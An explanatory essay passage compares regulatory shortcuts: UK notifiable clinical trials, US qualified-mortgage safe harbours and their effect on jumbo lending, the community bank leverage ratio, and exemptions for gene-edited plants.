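Anyone who wants to test a medicine on people in the United Kingdom needs authorisation from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which assesses the safety of the trial, and a favourable opinion from an ethics committee. Since 28 April 2026 a new class of "notifiable trials" can get the MHRA's authorisation without its full assessment. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, states that the trial qualifies. Under *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), it must meet at least one of these conditions:

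- Condition A: Every medicine under test has a UK licence, and the trial uses it as the licence allows or in a way that established medical practice supports.
- Condition B: The UK approved a trial of each medicine in the previous two years, for the same disease, at the same or a higher dose and frequency, and for at least as long. The route into the body and the manufacturing process must also be the same.
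- Condition C: The authorities in the European Union, another country in the European Economic Area or the United States have assessed and approved the trial.

The regulations exclude first tests of a medicine in humans, trials of gene, cell and tissue therapies, and trials with participants who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding. The sponsor must also have made reasonable enquiries and know of no significant safety concerns. The MHRA's *Inclusion and exclusion criteria for automatic authorisation* (2026) gives examples, including a hold on another trial of the medicine and a dose higher than any that people have taken before.

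Suppose the MHRA approved a trial 14 months ago in which adults with severe asthma took 50 milligrams of a new tablet twice a day for 12 weeks. A trial of 40 milligrams twice a day for eight weeks in similar patients, with tablets from the same process, meets Condition B. A 16-week trial does not, and neither does one in patients with mild asthma, because the guidance requires the same severity. If the sponsor waits another year, the earlier approval will be too old to rely on.

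Condition C relies on foreign regulators. In the United States, a trial can usually start 30 days after the sponsor files its plans unless the FDA orders a halt. The MHRA accepts 30 days without a halt as approval, so British staff may rely on an American decision not to object.

### The right to object

Under the regulations, the MHRA "may" rely on the sponsor's statement but does not have to. According to its guidance, *Clinical trials for medicines*, staff check each application against the criteria and reply within 14 days. Sponsors send the same documents as for any other trial so that, if staff object, the application goes to full review without being resubmitted. Sponsors cannot choose the slower route to be safe, because the MHRA may reject an eligible application that asks for full review.

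Staff can also object to a trial that meets every condition. *Additional criteria for notifiable trials* (2026) lists features that sponsors must point out in their covering letter. One is using a placebo in a trial of licensed medicines, since participants on a placebo face some risk with no expected benefit. Another is a protocol that differs from the version a foreign regulator approved.

A full review does not guarantee safety. In March 2006 six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received the first human doses of an experimental antibody, TGN1412, and all six suffered multiple organ failure. The MHRA had assessed and authorised the trial. A similar trial today would be excluded from the low-risk route and go to full review, so its participants would depend on the improvements regulators made to full reviews after the TGN1412 trial.

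### How much time the route saves

In October 2023 the MHRA introduced a voluntary 14-day approval scheme for the lowest-risk late-stage trials. In *New streamlined notification scheme for lowest-risk clinical trials*, it promised to cut its approval time by more than half, from the statutory 30 days. The 2026 regulations replaced this scheme and an older one for trials of licensed medicines, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *MHRA pilot to prepare sponsors for clinical trial regulation changes* (2025).

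A faster answer from the MHRA does not by itself start a trial sooner, because the ethics committee still has up to 30 days to decide. Sponsors save more time by avoiding the MHRA's questions. After an unfavourable first decision, a sponsor has up to 60 days to respond, and the authorities then aim to decide within ten more. Including seven days at the start to check that the application is valid, approval of an ordinary trial could take 107 days, or 37 if nobody raises a problem. Approval of a notifiable trial can still take 107 days if the MHRA accepts it but the ethics committee has questions.

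MHRA (2025) gives the example of a late-stage trial of a treatment for the bleeding disorder haemophilia A, which it says began several weeks earlier than expected. The broader figures do not isolate the effect of the short route. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA* (2025) reports that average approval times fell from 91 days in 2018 to 41 days in June 2025. That average covers all trials, and the MHRA also credits artificial intelligence and a wider review of its working methods for the fall. The same article describes a study by the MHRA and the University of Liverpool of more than 4,600 applications and amendments, which found that the MHRA had dealt with 99% of initial applications within 30 days, so the ordinary route was already meeting its deadline.

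Changes to trials already under way have a similar route. In a pilot between October 2025 and March 2026, the MHRA processed eligible changes in seven days on average, according to the Health Research Authority's *New UK clinical trials regulations now in force* (2026).

The MHRA expected about 20% of initial applications to qualify for the 2023 scheme, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft (2026) gives the same forecast for the 2026 route. If a fifth of applications no longer took any of the assessors' time, they would have 25% more time for each of the rest. The real gain would be smaller because someone still has to check the notifications.

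### Known recipes and risk classes

A monograph exempts an ingredient that experts have already studied, at the doses and for the uses they studied. Its weakness is the quality of that old evidence. The British route exempts a new trial because it belongs to a class that the MHRA considers low-risk. This depends on the trial being similar enough to earlier ones, and the drafters allowed only small differences. Each of the three conditions relies on a regulator somewhere having already reviewed the medicine or the trial, or at least having had the chance to object.

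A mistake also affects far more people under the American design than under the British one. FDA's mistake in accepting phenylephrine affected every product that used it, amounting to hundreds of millions of packs. A mistake about one British trial affects the people in that trial, who have consented and whose doctors are watching for side effects. The sponsor must report unexpected serious reactions, and the MHRA can require changes. Buyers of over-the-counter drugs have no such supervision, and few who had a stroke would connect it with a slimming pill they had taken.

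An approval under Condition B stops counting after two years, whereas an ingredient stays in a monograph until FDA removes it. An expiry date on monographs would make companies defend their ingredients regularly, but it could also remove cheap old medicines that no company would pay to test again.

The decongestants show why regulators might still prefer a list of exact ingredients. Phenylpropanolamine and pseudoephedrine differ by little more than one small group of atoms, and phenylephrine is a close relative that acts on the same system in the body. An exemption for decongestants similar to pseudoephedrine could easily have admitted the other two, although phenylpropanolamine caused strokes and phenylephrine does not relieve a blocked nose when swallowed.

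## Home loans and small banks in the United States

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American lenders made many home loans without checking whether the borrower could afford them. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires the check and lets borrowers sue if a lender skips it. The Act also created a safe harbour for "qualified mortgages", which lack certain risky features. In 2018 Congress similarly let small banks skip most of the calculation of how much capital they need if they hold plenty of it.

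In both cases the lender does the full review itself. Courts or bank examiners may check the work afterwards, but nobody else approves a loan before the lender makes it.

### Checking that a borrower can repay

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Dodd-Frank created, wrote the detailed rule, which took effect on 10 January 2014. A lender must make a "reasonable, good faith" determination that the borrower can repay. It must consider eight factors, including income, employment, other debts, property taxes, credit history and the share of income that will go to total debt payments, and verify them with reliable records. A lender that does this can offer any kind of loan, even an interest-only loan.

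The word "reasonable" creates legal risk for lenders. A borrower can sue for damages within three years, and can raise the same complaint as a defence against foreclosure at any time. The CFPB estimated that damages would average almost $30,000 in a suit within three years and over $50,000 in a foreclosure, plus both sides' legal costs. It expected such suits to be rare, so it put the expected cost at only 0.12% to 0.40% of the loan, or about $770 to $2,600 on a loan of $640,000.

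A lender that makes a qualified mortgage avoids most disputes over whether it properly checked that the borrower could repay. The loan cannot have a balance that grows over time, interest-only payments, a large final "balloon" payment, a term of more than 30 years, or fees above 3% of the loan, with some exceptions. Under the original rule, the borrower's total monthly debt payments also could not exceed 43% of monthly income before tax.

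The lender still has to verify the borrower's income and debts, so the safe harbour saves little paperwork. The lender benefits because a court will not second-guess its judgement. This makes the exemption partly a liability safe harbour, though the liability it removes is for a poor analysis.

### Two strengths of protection

Congress did not make clear how strong the protection should be. The heading of the Dodd-Frank section mentions both a safe harbour and a rebuttable presumption, and the text would support either. The CFPB used both, and the price of the loan determines which one applies. It measures price by comparing the loan's annual percentage rate, which includes most fees, with the average rate that lenders offer low-risk borrowers for a similar loan.

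If a first mortgage costs less than 1.5 percentage points above that benchmark, the protection is conclusive. A borrower who sues will lose once the lender proves that the loan qualifies. If the loan costs more, the lender has only a rebuttable presumption, and the borrower can still win by proving that the payments left too little to live on, given the income, debts and other regular expenses that the lender knew about.

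Suppose two borrowers each spent 42% of their income on debt, so both loans met the 43% limit. One earned $15,000 a month and had $8,700 left before tax. The other earned $2,500, had $1,450 left, and had told the lender about medical bills of $600 a month. A court could find that the lender should have refused the second loan if it was expensive, but the medical bills would not matter if it was cheap.

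The CFPB used price to decide which loans got the safe harbour because lenders charge more when they expect more defaults, and the worst abuses before the crisis involved expensive loans to people with poor credit. A right to sue is worth more to those borrowers, while for most others it would mainly add legal costs. The Federal Reserve had already used the same margin in a 2008 rule that required lenders to check whether borrowers could repay expensive loans.

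At first, few loans were expensive enough to fall under the weaker legal protection, because lenders had become cautious after the financial crisis. A sample of more than 140,000 large mortgages made between 2010 and 2015 included only 120 such loans.

### What happened at 43%

*Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2019) uses that sample to study how lenders reacted to the 43% limit. The study was possible because the limit applied to only part of the market. The CFPB had temporarily exempted loans that could be bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Most "jumbo" loans, which are too large for the two companies to buy, had to meet the limit.

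The three economists measured the effect on price by comparing interest rates on jumbo loans above and below 43%, before and after January 2014. The rates had moved together until then, but afterwards lenders charged an extra 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points for loans above the line. On the average jumbo loan, of about $640,000, this adds $13,000 to $20,000 in interest over 30 years. The gap was almost the same at every level of debt above 43%, so it probably was not caused by stronger borrowers moving below the line and leaving weaker ones behind. It was close to the CFPB's forecast of the cost to lenders.

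The effect on the number of loans is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the loans that lenders would have made without the rule. The economists estimated them by adjusting the 2013 distribution of jumbo loans for the changes in 2014 among smaller loans, which the limit did not affect. They tested the method on 13 earlier years in which no rule had changed, and the median error was under 1%.

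Of every 100 jumbo loans that would have had a debt-to-income ratio above 43% in 2014, about 65 were still made above 43%, about 20 moved to 43% or just below, and about 15 were not made. The number of loans fell by more than half between ratios of 43% and 44%. These estimates depend partly on how far below 43% the researchers looked for loans that had moved. Under other choices, the share that moved ranged from 19% to 27%, and the share not made ranged from 9% to 18%.

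Some borrowers met the limit by switching to an adjustable-rate loan, which starts with lower payments. When the economists included these loans, the share of loans that moved under the limit rose to about a third and the share that disappeared fell to 10%. Some of these borrowers took on a different risk, because an adjustable rate can rise later.

The lost lending came to at least $600 million in 2014, about 2% of the jumbo market. The total is small because the temporary exception covered so much of the rest of the mortgage market. Applying the same percentage to all home-purchase loans gives about $12 billion a year, an extrapolation the economists call naive.

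### Why a small cost had a large effect

Lenders could still make loans to borrowers with debt-to-income ratios above 43%. Kellogg Insight's *Measuring the Impact of Dodd–Frank on Household Leverage*, a summary from the business school where two of the economists worked, explains that the lender only had to be ready to defend its analysis of the borrower's ability to repay. The CFPB therefore expected small price increases and few refusals. Price increases were small, but lenders refused more loans than the CFPB had expected.

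The drop probably came from lenders turning people away, not from borrowers choosing to borrow less. A typical borrower from 2013, with a $622,000 loan at 4.08% and debt payments of 45% of income, would have had to borrow about $594,000, or 4.4% less, to bring those payments down to 43%. Earlier research on how borrowers respond to interest rates suggests that an increase of 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points would lead someone to borrow at most 0.45% less.

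DeFusco and colleagues suggest that some lenders could not check the evidence they would need in court. Many lenders rely on brokers to collect borrowers' documents, and brokers have less reason to be careful because the lender owes the damages. Investors who later buy the loan can also be liable. After the rule took effect, the share of jumbo loans that came through brokers and other third parties fell by about 30 percentage points among loans with debt-to-income ratios above 43%, compared with loans below that line. The share that the original lender did not keep also fell by about 5 points on the same comparison, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

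The break-even formula counts only the price of a needless review, but requiring one can also mean that the product is not offered at all. For many lenders the full review was not a realistic option, even though its expected cost was small, because nobody could say in advance what would satisfy a court. By the start of 2019 no borrower had sued, so the courts had provided no guidance. However, the figures cover only the first year, and some lenders may have returned once they had more experience.

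### Little effect on defaults

A safe harbour with these costs could still be worthwhile if loans just above the line were much riskier than loans just below it. The economists looked at loans made between 2005 and 2008 and found that jumbo loans above 43% had defaulted about as often as those just below. Among mortgages of all sizes, borrowers with higher debt payments did default more, but not by enough for the rule to have helped much. If it had covered the whole market and shifted loans as it did in 2014, the share of 2007 loans in default after five years would have been about 0.2 percentage points lower. That share was as high as 24%, so the rule would have prevented fewer than one default in a hundred.

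Rice Business' *How a Rule to Protect Consumers Reduced Access to Credit*, a summary from the university where Johnson now teaches, concludes that the rule wrongly assumed a strong link between debt payments and default. The evidence supports this for the 43% limit but not for the rest of the safe harbour, since the study did not test the ban on growing balances or interest-only payments. Before the crisis, lenders also often recorded unverified incomes, which would make any link between income and default harder to detect in the data. The version of the study that DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2020) published in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same main results for prices and lending.

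The economists point out that a limit on debt payments may have other benefits. For example, households with lighter debts may cut their spending less in a recession, which helps everyone else. The economists also suggest that the size of the loan relative to the value of the house is a better guide to default.

### An exception for most of the market

The CFPB feared that the new rule would make lenders cut back sharply, so it gave qualified status to any loan that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy, as long as it had none of the other risky features. Loans that federal agencies could insure received similar treatment. In 2014 the two groups made up about 95% of the market. The 43% limit applied mainly to the remaining 5%, the jumbo loans, whose borrowers had better credit scores and made larger down payments than other borrowers. The limit therefore mostly did not apply to the people most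 at risk of a bad loan.

For loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy, the CFPB in effect let the two companies decide which ones qualified for the safe harbour. There is a case for this, because the companies lose money when borrowers default and see far more loans than any regulator. But the CFPB also lost control over the limits of the safe harbour. During the period of the study, Fannie Mae's software rejected most loans with debt payments above 45% of income. In July 2017 the company raised that limit to 50%, which expanded the safe harbour without any change to the CFPB's rule. The two companies had also been under government control since their rescue in 2008, so taxpayers would have borne much of the cost of a mistake.

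The exception was due to end in January 2021, or earlier if the government released the companies. The CFPB calculated that about 950,000 of the loans made in 2018, roughly one in six, qualified only because of it. If the 43% limit had applied to those loans, many of the borrowers would have paid more or gone without a loan. The CFPB had estimated that 76% of loans made in 2011 could meet the ordinary conditions, while the data company CoreLogic thought the share could be as low as 52%.

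### From a debt limit to a price limit

In December 2020 the CFPB replaced the 43% limit on a borrower's debt-to-income ratio with a limit on the loan's price. A first mortgage now qualifies if its annual percentage rate is less than 2.25 points above the benchmark, with wider margins for small loans. The 1.5-point line between conclusive and rebuttable protection did not change. Lenders must still consider the borrower's debts and income, but no particular ratio disqualifies the loan. The CFPB later gave lenders until October 2022 to switch, and until then it kept the exception for loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy.

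Suppose the benchmark is 6.5% and the loan is $300,000.

| Annual percentage rate | Status if the loan meets the other conditions |
|---|---|
| Below 8% | Qualified, with conclusive protection |
| 8% to just under 8.75% | Qualified, with a rebuttable presumption |
| 8.75% or more | Not qualified, so the lender must be able to defend its analysis |

The CFPB justified the change by arguing that a loan's price reflects everything a lender knows about the borrower, including savings and credit history, while the debt ratio reflects only one factor. In its data, borrowers with higher-priced loans were consistently more likely to fall behind early. It also said that lenders found the old limit's rigid instructions for calculating income hard to apply to self-employed people.

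Borrowers just above the 43% debt-to-income limit could get under it by taking an adjustable rate, which did not make them safer, whereas a lender has to charge the borrower less to get under a price limit.

A loan's price is an imperfect measure of whether the borrower can repay. A borrower with a large down payment may get a cheap loan despite a low income, because the lender can recover its money by selling the house. The test also depends on investors' judgement of risk. When investors are complacent, as many were before 2007, the extra charge for risky loans shrinks and more of them qualify, so the test is likely to be most lenient just before a crisis.

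The rule may change again. In March 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14393, which requires the CFPB to review it (Mondaq's *CFPB Policy Update* (2026)). The agency's 6 July agenda listed the qualified mortgage definitions at the "pre-rule" stage, meaning it had not yet proposed any changes to them (National Law Review's *CFPB's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026)). Its first request for comments under the order, on 9 July, dealt with mortgage paperwork and the right to cancel a loan (National Law Review's *CFPB Seeks Comment on Changes to Mortgage Disclosure and Rescission Requirements* (2026)).

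### One ratio instead of four

A bank's capital is roughly its owners' money, which comes from selling shares and keeping past profits. If borrowers fail to repay, the owners lose this money before depositors lose anything, so regulators want banks with riskier assets to hold more capital.

Under the ordinary rules, a bank sorts its assets into classes and multiplies each by a risk weight, such as 0% for US government bonds and 100% for most business loans. It then compares its capital with the total. To count as well capitalised, which spares it various restrictions, a bank needs to pass four tests:

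- Common equity, the most basic form of capital, of at least 6.5% of risk-weighted assets.
- Tier 1 capital, which adds certain preferred shares, of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets.
- Total capital, which also adds items such as reserves for bad loans, of at least 10% of risk-weighted assets.
- Tier 1 capital of at least 5% of all assets, without any weights.

In a 2018 law, Congress told regulators to let small banks rely on the leverage ratio alone if they kept it above a higher minimum, set between 8% and 10%. Regulators chose 9%, starting in January 2020. A bank that exceeds this minimum, called the community bank leverage ratio, counts as meeting all the other capital tests.

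The bank must also have less than $10 billion in assets. Its off-balance-sheet commitments, such as unused credit lines, may not exceed 25% of assets, and the assets and liabilities it holds for trading may not exceed 5%. These conditions exclude banks whose risks a simple ratio would not reflect. A bank opts in or out through its quarterly report to regulators.

### One bank's figures both ways

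This example applies the ordinary risk weights to a hypothetical bank. The bank has $500 million in assets, $42.5 million in tier 1 capital, all of it common equity, and $4 million in reserves for bad loans.

| | Amount ($ million) | Risk weight | Weighted amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and US government bonds | 60 | 0% | 0 |
| Securities guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | 40 | 20% | 8 |
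| Home loans | 150 | 50% | 75 |
| Business and farm loans | 240 | 100% | 240 |
| Loans more than 90 days late | 4 | 150% | 6 |
| Buildings and other assets | 6 | 100% | 6 |
| Unused credit lines of $40 million, counted at half | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Total | 500, plus the credit lines | | 355 |

Common equity and tier 1 capital are both 12% of the weighted total, and total capital is 13.1%. The leverage ratio is 42.5 ÷ 500, or 8.5%. The bank comfortably passes all four ordinary tests. The main work is filling in the table, because staff have to put every asset into the right class and keep the records to prove it.

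Under the community bank leverage ratio framework, a small bank needs to calculate only its leverage ratio. A bank with a ratio of 8.5% would have failed the original 9% requirement but meets the 8% requirement that replaced it in July 2026.

But the short route requires more capital. Under the ordinary rules, the strictest of the four tests for this bank is total capital, which requires $35.5 million. Reserves cover $4 million of that, leaving $31.5 million. To pay dividends freely, the bank also needs a separate buffer, which raises this to about $33.3 million. The short route requires just over $40 million, or $45 million at the old level. If each dollar of capital costs the bank five cents a year more than a dollar of deposits, the difference between $31.5 million and $40 million costs $425,000 a year.

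Now suppose the bank replaces its home loans, its guaranteed securities and half of its cash and government bonds with business loans. Its weighted assets rise to $492 million and its total capital falls to 9.5% of that amount, so it would no longer count as well capitalised under the ordinary rules. It would still count as well capitalised on the short route, because its leverage ratio is still 8.5%. Regulators can require more capital from an individual bank, but an examiner would first have to notice the change.

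### Why half the banks stayed out

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation share the supervision of American banks. Their *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) reports that 3,638 banks qualified for the short route in June 2025 and 1,693 of them (47%) used it. That share had hardly changed since 2020.

Smaller banks were more likely to join, because they have less business over which to spread the cost of the calculation. Among qualifying banking groups with less than $500 million in assets, 57% used the ratio, compared with 28% of those with more than $1 billion.

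A bank's margin above the requirement also affected whether it joined. Only 31% of banks with leverage ratios between 9% and 10% took part. One bad year could push such a bank below 9%, and it would then have two quarters to return to the full calculation. Some banks that joined kept their old systems running in case this happened, so they saved little. The American Bankers Association told the agencies that community banks cited the 9% level and the short grace period as reasons for not joining, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies finalize changes to community bank leverage ratio* (2026).

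This cannot be the whole explanation, because 629 of the 1,467 banks with ratios above 12% also stayed out. The saving was probably too small to matter for many of them. In 2020 the agencies estimated that preparing a quarterly report took an average of 3.5 fewer hours than before, mostly because of the new ratio. They had assumed that 60% of banks would adopt it, so the saving for each adopter was at most about six hours a quarter. The estimate excludes other work, such as maintaining records, but a bank that already has the systems may see little reason to switch.

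The ordinary rules also let most banks hold less capital, which helps a bank that wants to grow. A bank generally has to show regulators its risk-based ratios anyway if a planned merger would end its use of the short route. The agencies warned that any cut in the ordinary requirements, which they proposed to revise in March 2026, could further reduce interest in the short route.

### From 9% to 8%

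In November 2025, the agencies proposed lowering the requirement to 8%, the minimum that Congress allowed. They received about 30 comments, and nobody opposed the lower ratio. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced on 23 April that the agencies had adopted the proposal without change, and the new ratio took effect on 1 July.

The grace period also doubled, to four quarters. A bank that stops meeting a condition now has that long to meet the conditions again or return to the full calculation, provided its leverage ratio stays above 7%. If the bank in the example lost $3 million, its ratio would fall to about 7.9% and it would enter the grace period. If it lost $8 million, its ratio would fall to about 6.9% and it would have to do the full calculation for that quarter. A bank can't use the grace period if it has already used it in eight of the previous 20 quarters, or if it stopped qualifying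 because of a merger.

The agencies supported the longer period with records of 210 banks that had entered the shorter one between mid-2022 and the end of 2024. Of these, 119 recovered within two quarters each time and stayed. Another 28 had to leave but met the conditions again within four quarters, so the new rule would have let them stay.

In June 2025, another 480 banks would have qualified under the lower requirement. A more recent count is 348, with only 60 community banks still excluded (Walker (2026), in *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks*). To predict how many would join, the agencies assumed that a bank's choice depends only on its margin above the requirement, so a bank at 9.5% would now behave as a bank at 10.5% did before.

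| Leverage ratio | Banks meeting the other conditions | Share on the short route, June 2025 | Predicted share at the 8% requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% to 9% | 480 | 4%, in the grace period | 31% |
| 9% to 10% | 869 | 31% | 43% |
| 10% to 11% | 755 | 43% | 48% |
| 11% to 12% | 547 | 48% | 57% |
| Above 12% | 1,467 | 57% | 57% |

This would put 2,039 banks on the short route, an increase of 323. The agencies call the estimate imprecise, and past experience also suggests caution. When Congress temporarily lowered the requirement to 8% in 2020, during the pandemic, only 141 more banks joined in the first quarter of the change, though some may have been put off because they knew it was temporary.

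The agencies' arguments for the lower ratio are in tension. They estimated that banks already on the short route could expand by $64 billion, about 8% of their assets, without raising more capital, and counted this as a benefit because it could support more lending. They also argued that the change would do little harm, partly because banks had barely reacted to earlier changes in the requirement. When the requirement rose from 8% to 9% between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022, the combined leverage ratio of banks on the short route rose only from 13.39% to 13.47%. If banks do not react this time, most of the $64 billion expansion will not happen, and if they do expand, their capital ratios will fall. A small reaction is more likely because the median bank on the short route had a ratio of 11.9% in June 2025, well above both the old and new requirements.

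National Law Review's *Less Capital, Fewer Problems?* (2026) explains why small banks keep so much capital. They often cannot sell shares quickly in a crisis, so in a recession their directors may have to put in their own money. The article welcomes the change but suggests that bankers who lived through 2008 might advise caution.

Banks seem to take somewhat more risk once they stop weighting their assets. The share of loans in a bank's assets rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points in the year after joining, but did not jump in the years before or after. The agencies also cite two working papers on the original ratio, by Liu and by Lu, which together found that banks on the short route moved towards higher-yielding assets such as unsecured loans and had modestly more bad loans. The effects varied from bank to bank and were small overall. A severe recession would be a harder test, and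 the regime has not faced one since 2020, when government aid kept many borrowers from defaulting.

### Extra capital or missing hazards

A mortgage qualifies for its safe harbour by lacking hazardous features, as an exempt polymer does. A small bank instead qualifies by holding extra capital and staying within limits on its size, trading and commitments, and it may then hold almost any loans it likes.

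The main advantage of capital is that it protects a bank without anyone having to predict what will go wrong. The CFPB had to decide which loan features were dangerous, and its 43% limit on debt-to-income ratios turned out to be a poor dividing line. EPA had to predict how polymers break down and missed the fluorinated ones. A bank with $40 million of capital can absorb $40 million of losses, whether they come from farm loans, fraud or a fall in house prices. A mistake in the exemption's conditions is therefore less serious, because the bank still has capital to absorb losses.

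But capital covers only losses that fall on the bank. It would not help a borrower who lost a home, or a woman who had a stroke after taking a slimming pill, unless someone could prove the cause and claim the money. Capital is also limited, and once a bank's losses exceed it, the FDIC's insurance fund pays most depositors. A safe harbour that firms can buy therefore suits harms that people can measure in money, trace to a firm and expect to stay below some amount.

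The two kinds of safe harbour also attract different users. Removing a toxic ingredient or an interest-only period makes a product safer whoever does it, but the capital route demands the most extra capital from the safest banks. A bank full of government bonds needs little capital under the ordinary rules and would need much more under the capital route, while a bank full of business loans would need little extra. The terms therefore favour riskier banks. At present this is more of a concern in theory. Among 1,768 qualifying banking groups not using the capital route, the agencies found only five for which an 8% leverage ratio would be less strict than the ordinary tier 1 test. For the rest, the extra capital gives some protection against the risks that the simple ratio ignores.

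Regulators can also keep checking a bank's capital, because banks report it every quarter. A bank that no longer qualifies loses the exemption within a year or so. A mortgage is assessed as of the day the borrower signs, and its status usually does not change if the borrower later loses a job, because the law requires only that the lender's decision was reasonable at the time.

Since 2021, some mortgages have been able to qualify for the safe harbour after three years of repayment. The loan must be a fixed-rate first mortgage with none of the banned features, and the lender must generally keep it on its own books for those three years. If the borrower pays almost entirely on time, the lender gets conclusive protection, whatever the loan's price. The CFPB reasoned that a borrower who has kept up the payments for three years could probably afford the loan at the start, and that a lender that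 expects to bear the losses has reason to check that the borrower can afford it.

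## Gene-edited plants in the United States and Europe

A gene-edited plant qualifies for an exemption mainly by resembling plants that breeders could have produced without gene editing, whereas a polymer can qualify by being large and a small bank by holding extra capital. The United States adopted a safe harbour on this basis in 2020, and a federal court struck it down in 2024. The European Union adopted its own version in June 2026, and it applies from July 2028.

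### Foreign genes and small edits

DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, called nucleotides, and most genes are stretches of DNA that contain the instructions for making a protein. The first genetically modified crops were transgenic, meaning they contained genes from unrelated species. Bt maize, for example, makes an insecticidal protein using a gene from a soil bacterium. Breeders could not have produced it by crossing, because maize and bacteria do not interbreed.

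Gene editing can change a plant without leaving any foreign DNA in it. A tool such as CRISPR cuts the plant's DNA at a chosen place, and when the cell repairs the cut it often loses or adds a few letters, which can switch a gene off. Similar changes happen in nature, and breeders have caused them for decades by treating seeds with radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants.

Regulators distinguished between the two methods partly because a foreign gene usually adds a protein that the crop has never contained. Full review of edited plants would also be hard to enforce. European laboratories reported in 2023 that they could not tell an edited plant from a conventionally bred one with the same DNA, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). If inspectors cannot detect a breach, full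 review mainly burdens the companies that obey the law.

### The American exemption

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has regulated genetically engineered plants since 1987 under laws against plant pests, which are organisms that injure plants. EPA regulates pesticides and FDA regulates food. If a developer had used a plant pest to make a plant, USDA presumed that the plant was a pest risk until the developer proved otherwise. Most developers had used one, because the usual way to carry a gene into a plant was *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes plant tumours.

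This trigger depended on the method rather than the hazard. A developer who modified a weedy grass without using any pest could avoid review altogether. USDA acknowledged the problem and proposed new rules in 2008, which drew more than 88,000 comments. It withdrew them in 2015, proposed another version in January 2017, and withdrew that one within ten months.

The rule it finally issued in May 2020, in part 340 of its regulations, exempted plants with a single change of one of these types:

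- A change that results when the cell repairs a cut without a template to copy from.
- The replacement of one DNA letter pair by another.
- The addition of a gene that already exists among plants the crop can breed with, or an edit that matches a known version of such a gene.

Developers decided for themselves whether a plant qualified. They could ask USDA for a letter confirming that it did, and the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that they routinely asked. By December 2024, USDA had exempted at least 99 plants. The rule also exempted new plants, including transgenic ones, that combined a species, a trait and a biological mechanism that USDA had already found safe.

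### Why the court set the rule aside

Farming and environmental groups sued in 2021. On 2 December 2024, Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for them on two points (*Order re Summary Judgment*, 2024).

He found that USDA had not explained why it left weeds out of the rule. Congress had widened USDA's powers over harmful weeds in 2000. USDA's auditors recommended in 2005 and 2015 that it use those powers for engineered plants, and USDA said in 2017 that reviewing only pest risks was not enough. In 2020 it kept its existing approach to weeds, saying this had "functioned well over the years", without addressing its earlier concerns.

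The other error concerned the exemption for changes that breeding could produce. USDA had relied on a 1989 National Research Council report, which found the risks of conventionally bred plants manageable. But a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study concluded that assuming all such crops carry acceptable risks "is not scientifically justified". USDA did not mention this conflict when it justified the exemption in the rule. In its defence, USDA cited the 2002 study's finding that genetic engineering created no new categories of risk.

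The judge upheld the exemption for previously reviewed combinations and USDA's decision not to require field-test data. The 2002 study counted against both, but USDA had acknowledged it and explained that 30 years of reviews had led it to a different view. The judge did not decide that edited plants were dangerous or that USDA could not exempt them, so the conventional-breeding exemption might have survived if USDA had added a few paragraphs of explanation.

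USDA asked the judge to strike down only the faulty parts but did not explain how he could separate the weed error from the rest of the rule. The industry groups that joined the case offered no evidence of the harm they predicted. The judge set aside the whole rule from that day on, but let the plants already exempt keep their status because undoing those decisions would be "an invitation to chaos". Beveridge & Diamond, another law firm, reports that USDA immediately confirmed that its earlier letters and permits remained valid.

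USDA had added two more exemptions weeks before the ruling. Agri-Pulse, a farming news service, quoted one of the plaintiff groups as saying there was "no way those exemptions can stand".

### Back to the rules of 1987

The judgment restored the earlier rules, and USDA changed the official text to match on 16 June 2025. A developer again needs a permit to move or plant a regulated organism, though a notification is enough for some lower-risk plants. To have a plant exempted from these controls, the developer must petition USDA and show that the plant is not a pest risk.

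*Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (Duane Morris, 2026) describes two petitions that USDA opened for comment in November 2026, which show how much work a petition can take. Pioneer, a seed company, supported its petition for insect-resistant maize with five years of field tests, the plant's full DNA sequence and a comparison with ordinary maize on 15 measures at 12 sites. The other petition, from Mozza Foods, is for a soybean that makes cow's milk proteins. The soybean is subject to the rules because the company used *Agrobacterium* to modify it. USDA is supposed to answer within 180 days of receiving a complete petition, but reviews often take longer. Both plants are transgenic, so most of the 2020 exemptions would not have covered them anyway.

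Since July 2025, USDA has cut some of the work by first checking whether a plant falls under the rules and by no longer preparing a separate environmental analysis for each petition.

In May 2026 USDA asked the public whether it should keep treating engineered organisms differently from others. In its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), USDA argues that decades of reviews have not revealed materially different risks in engineered plants. It suggests regulating them under part 330, the general rules for plant pests. USDA later extended the comment deadline, originally 15 June.

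In its response, *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), the Weed Science Society of America urged USDA to keep part 340 until the staff who run part 330 have a comparable science-based framework. By late November, USDA had not proposed a new rule, and the old rules still applied.

### From the 2018 ruling to a new European law

The EU's main law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), from 2001, exempts plants bred through mutagenesis, the deliberate creation of mutations. A French farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, and other groups argued that the exemption should not cover newer techniques. On 25 July 2018 the Court of Justice agreed, holding that it covered only methods with a long safety record, not those that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001.

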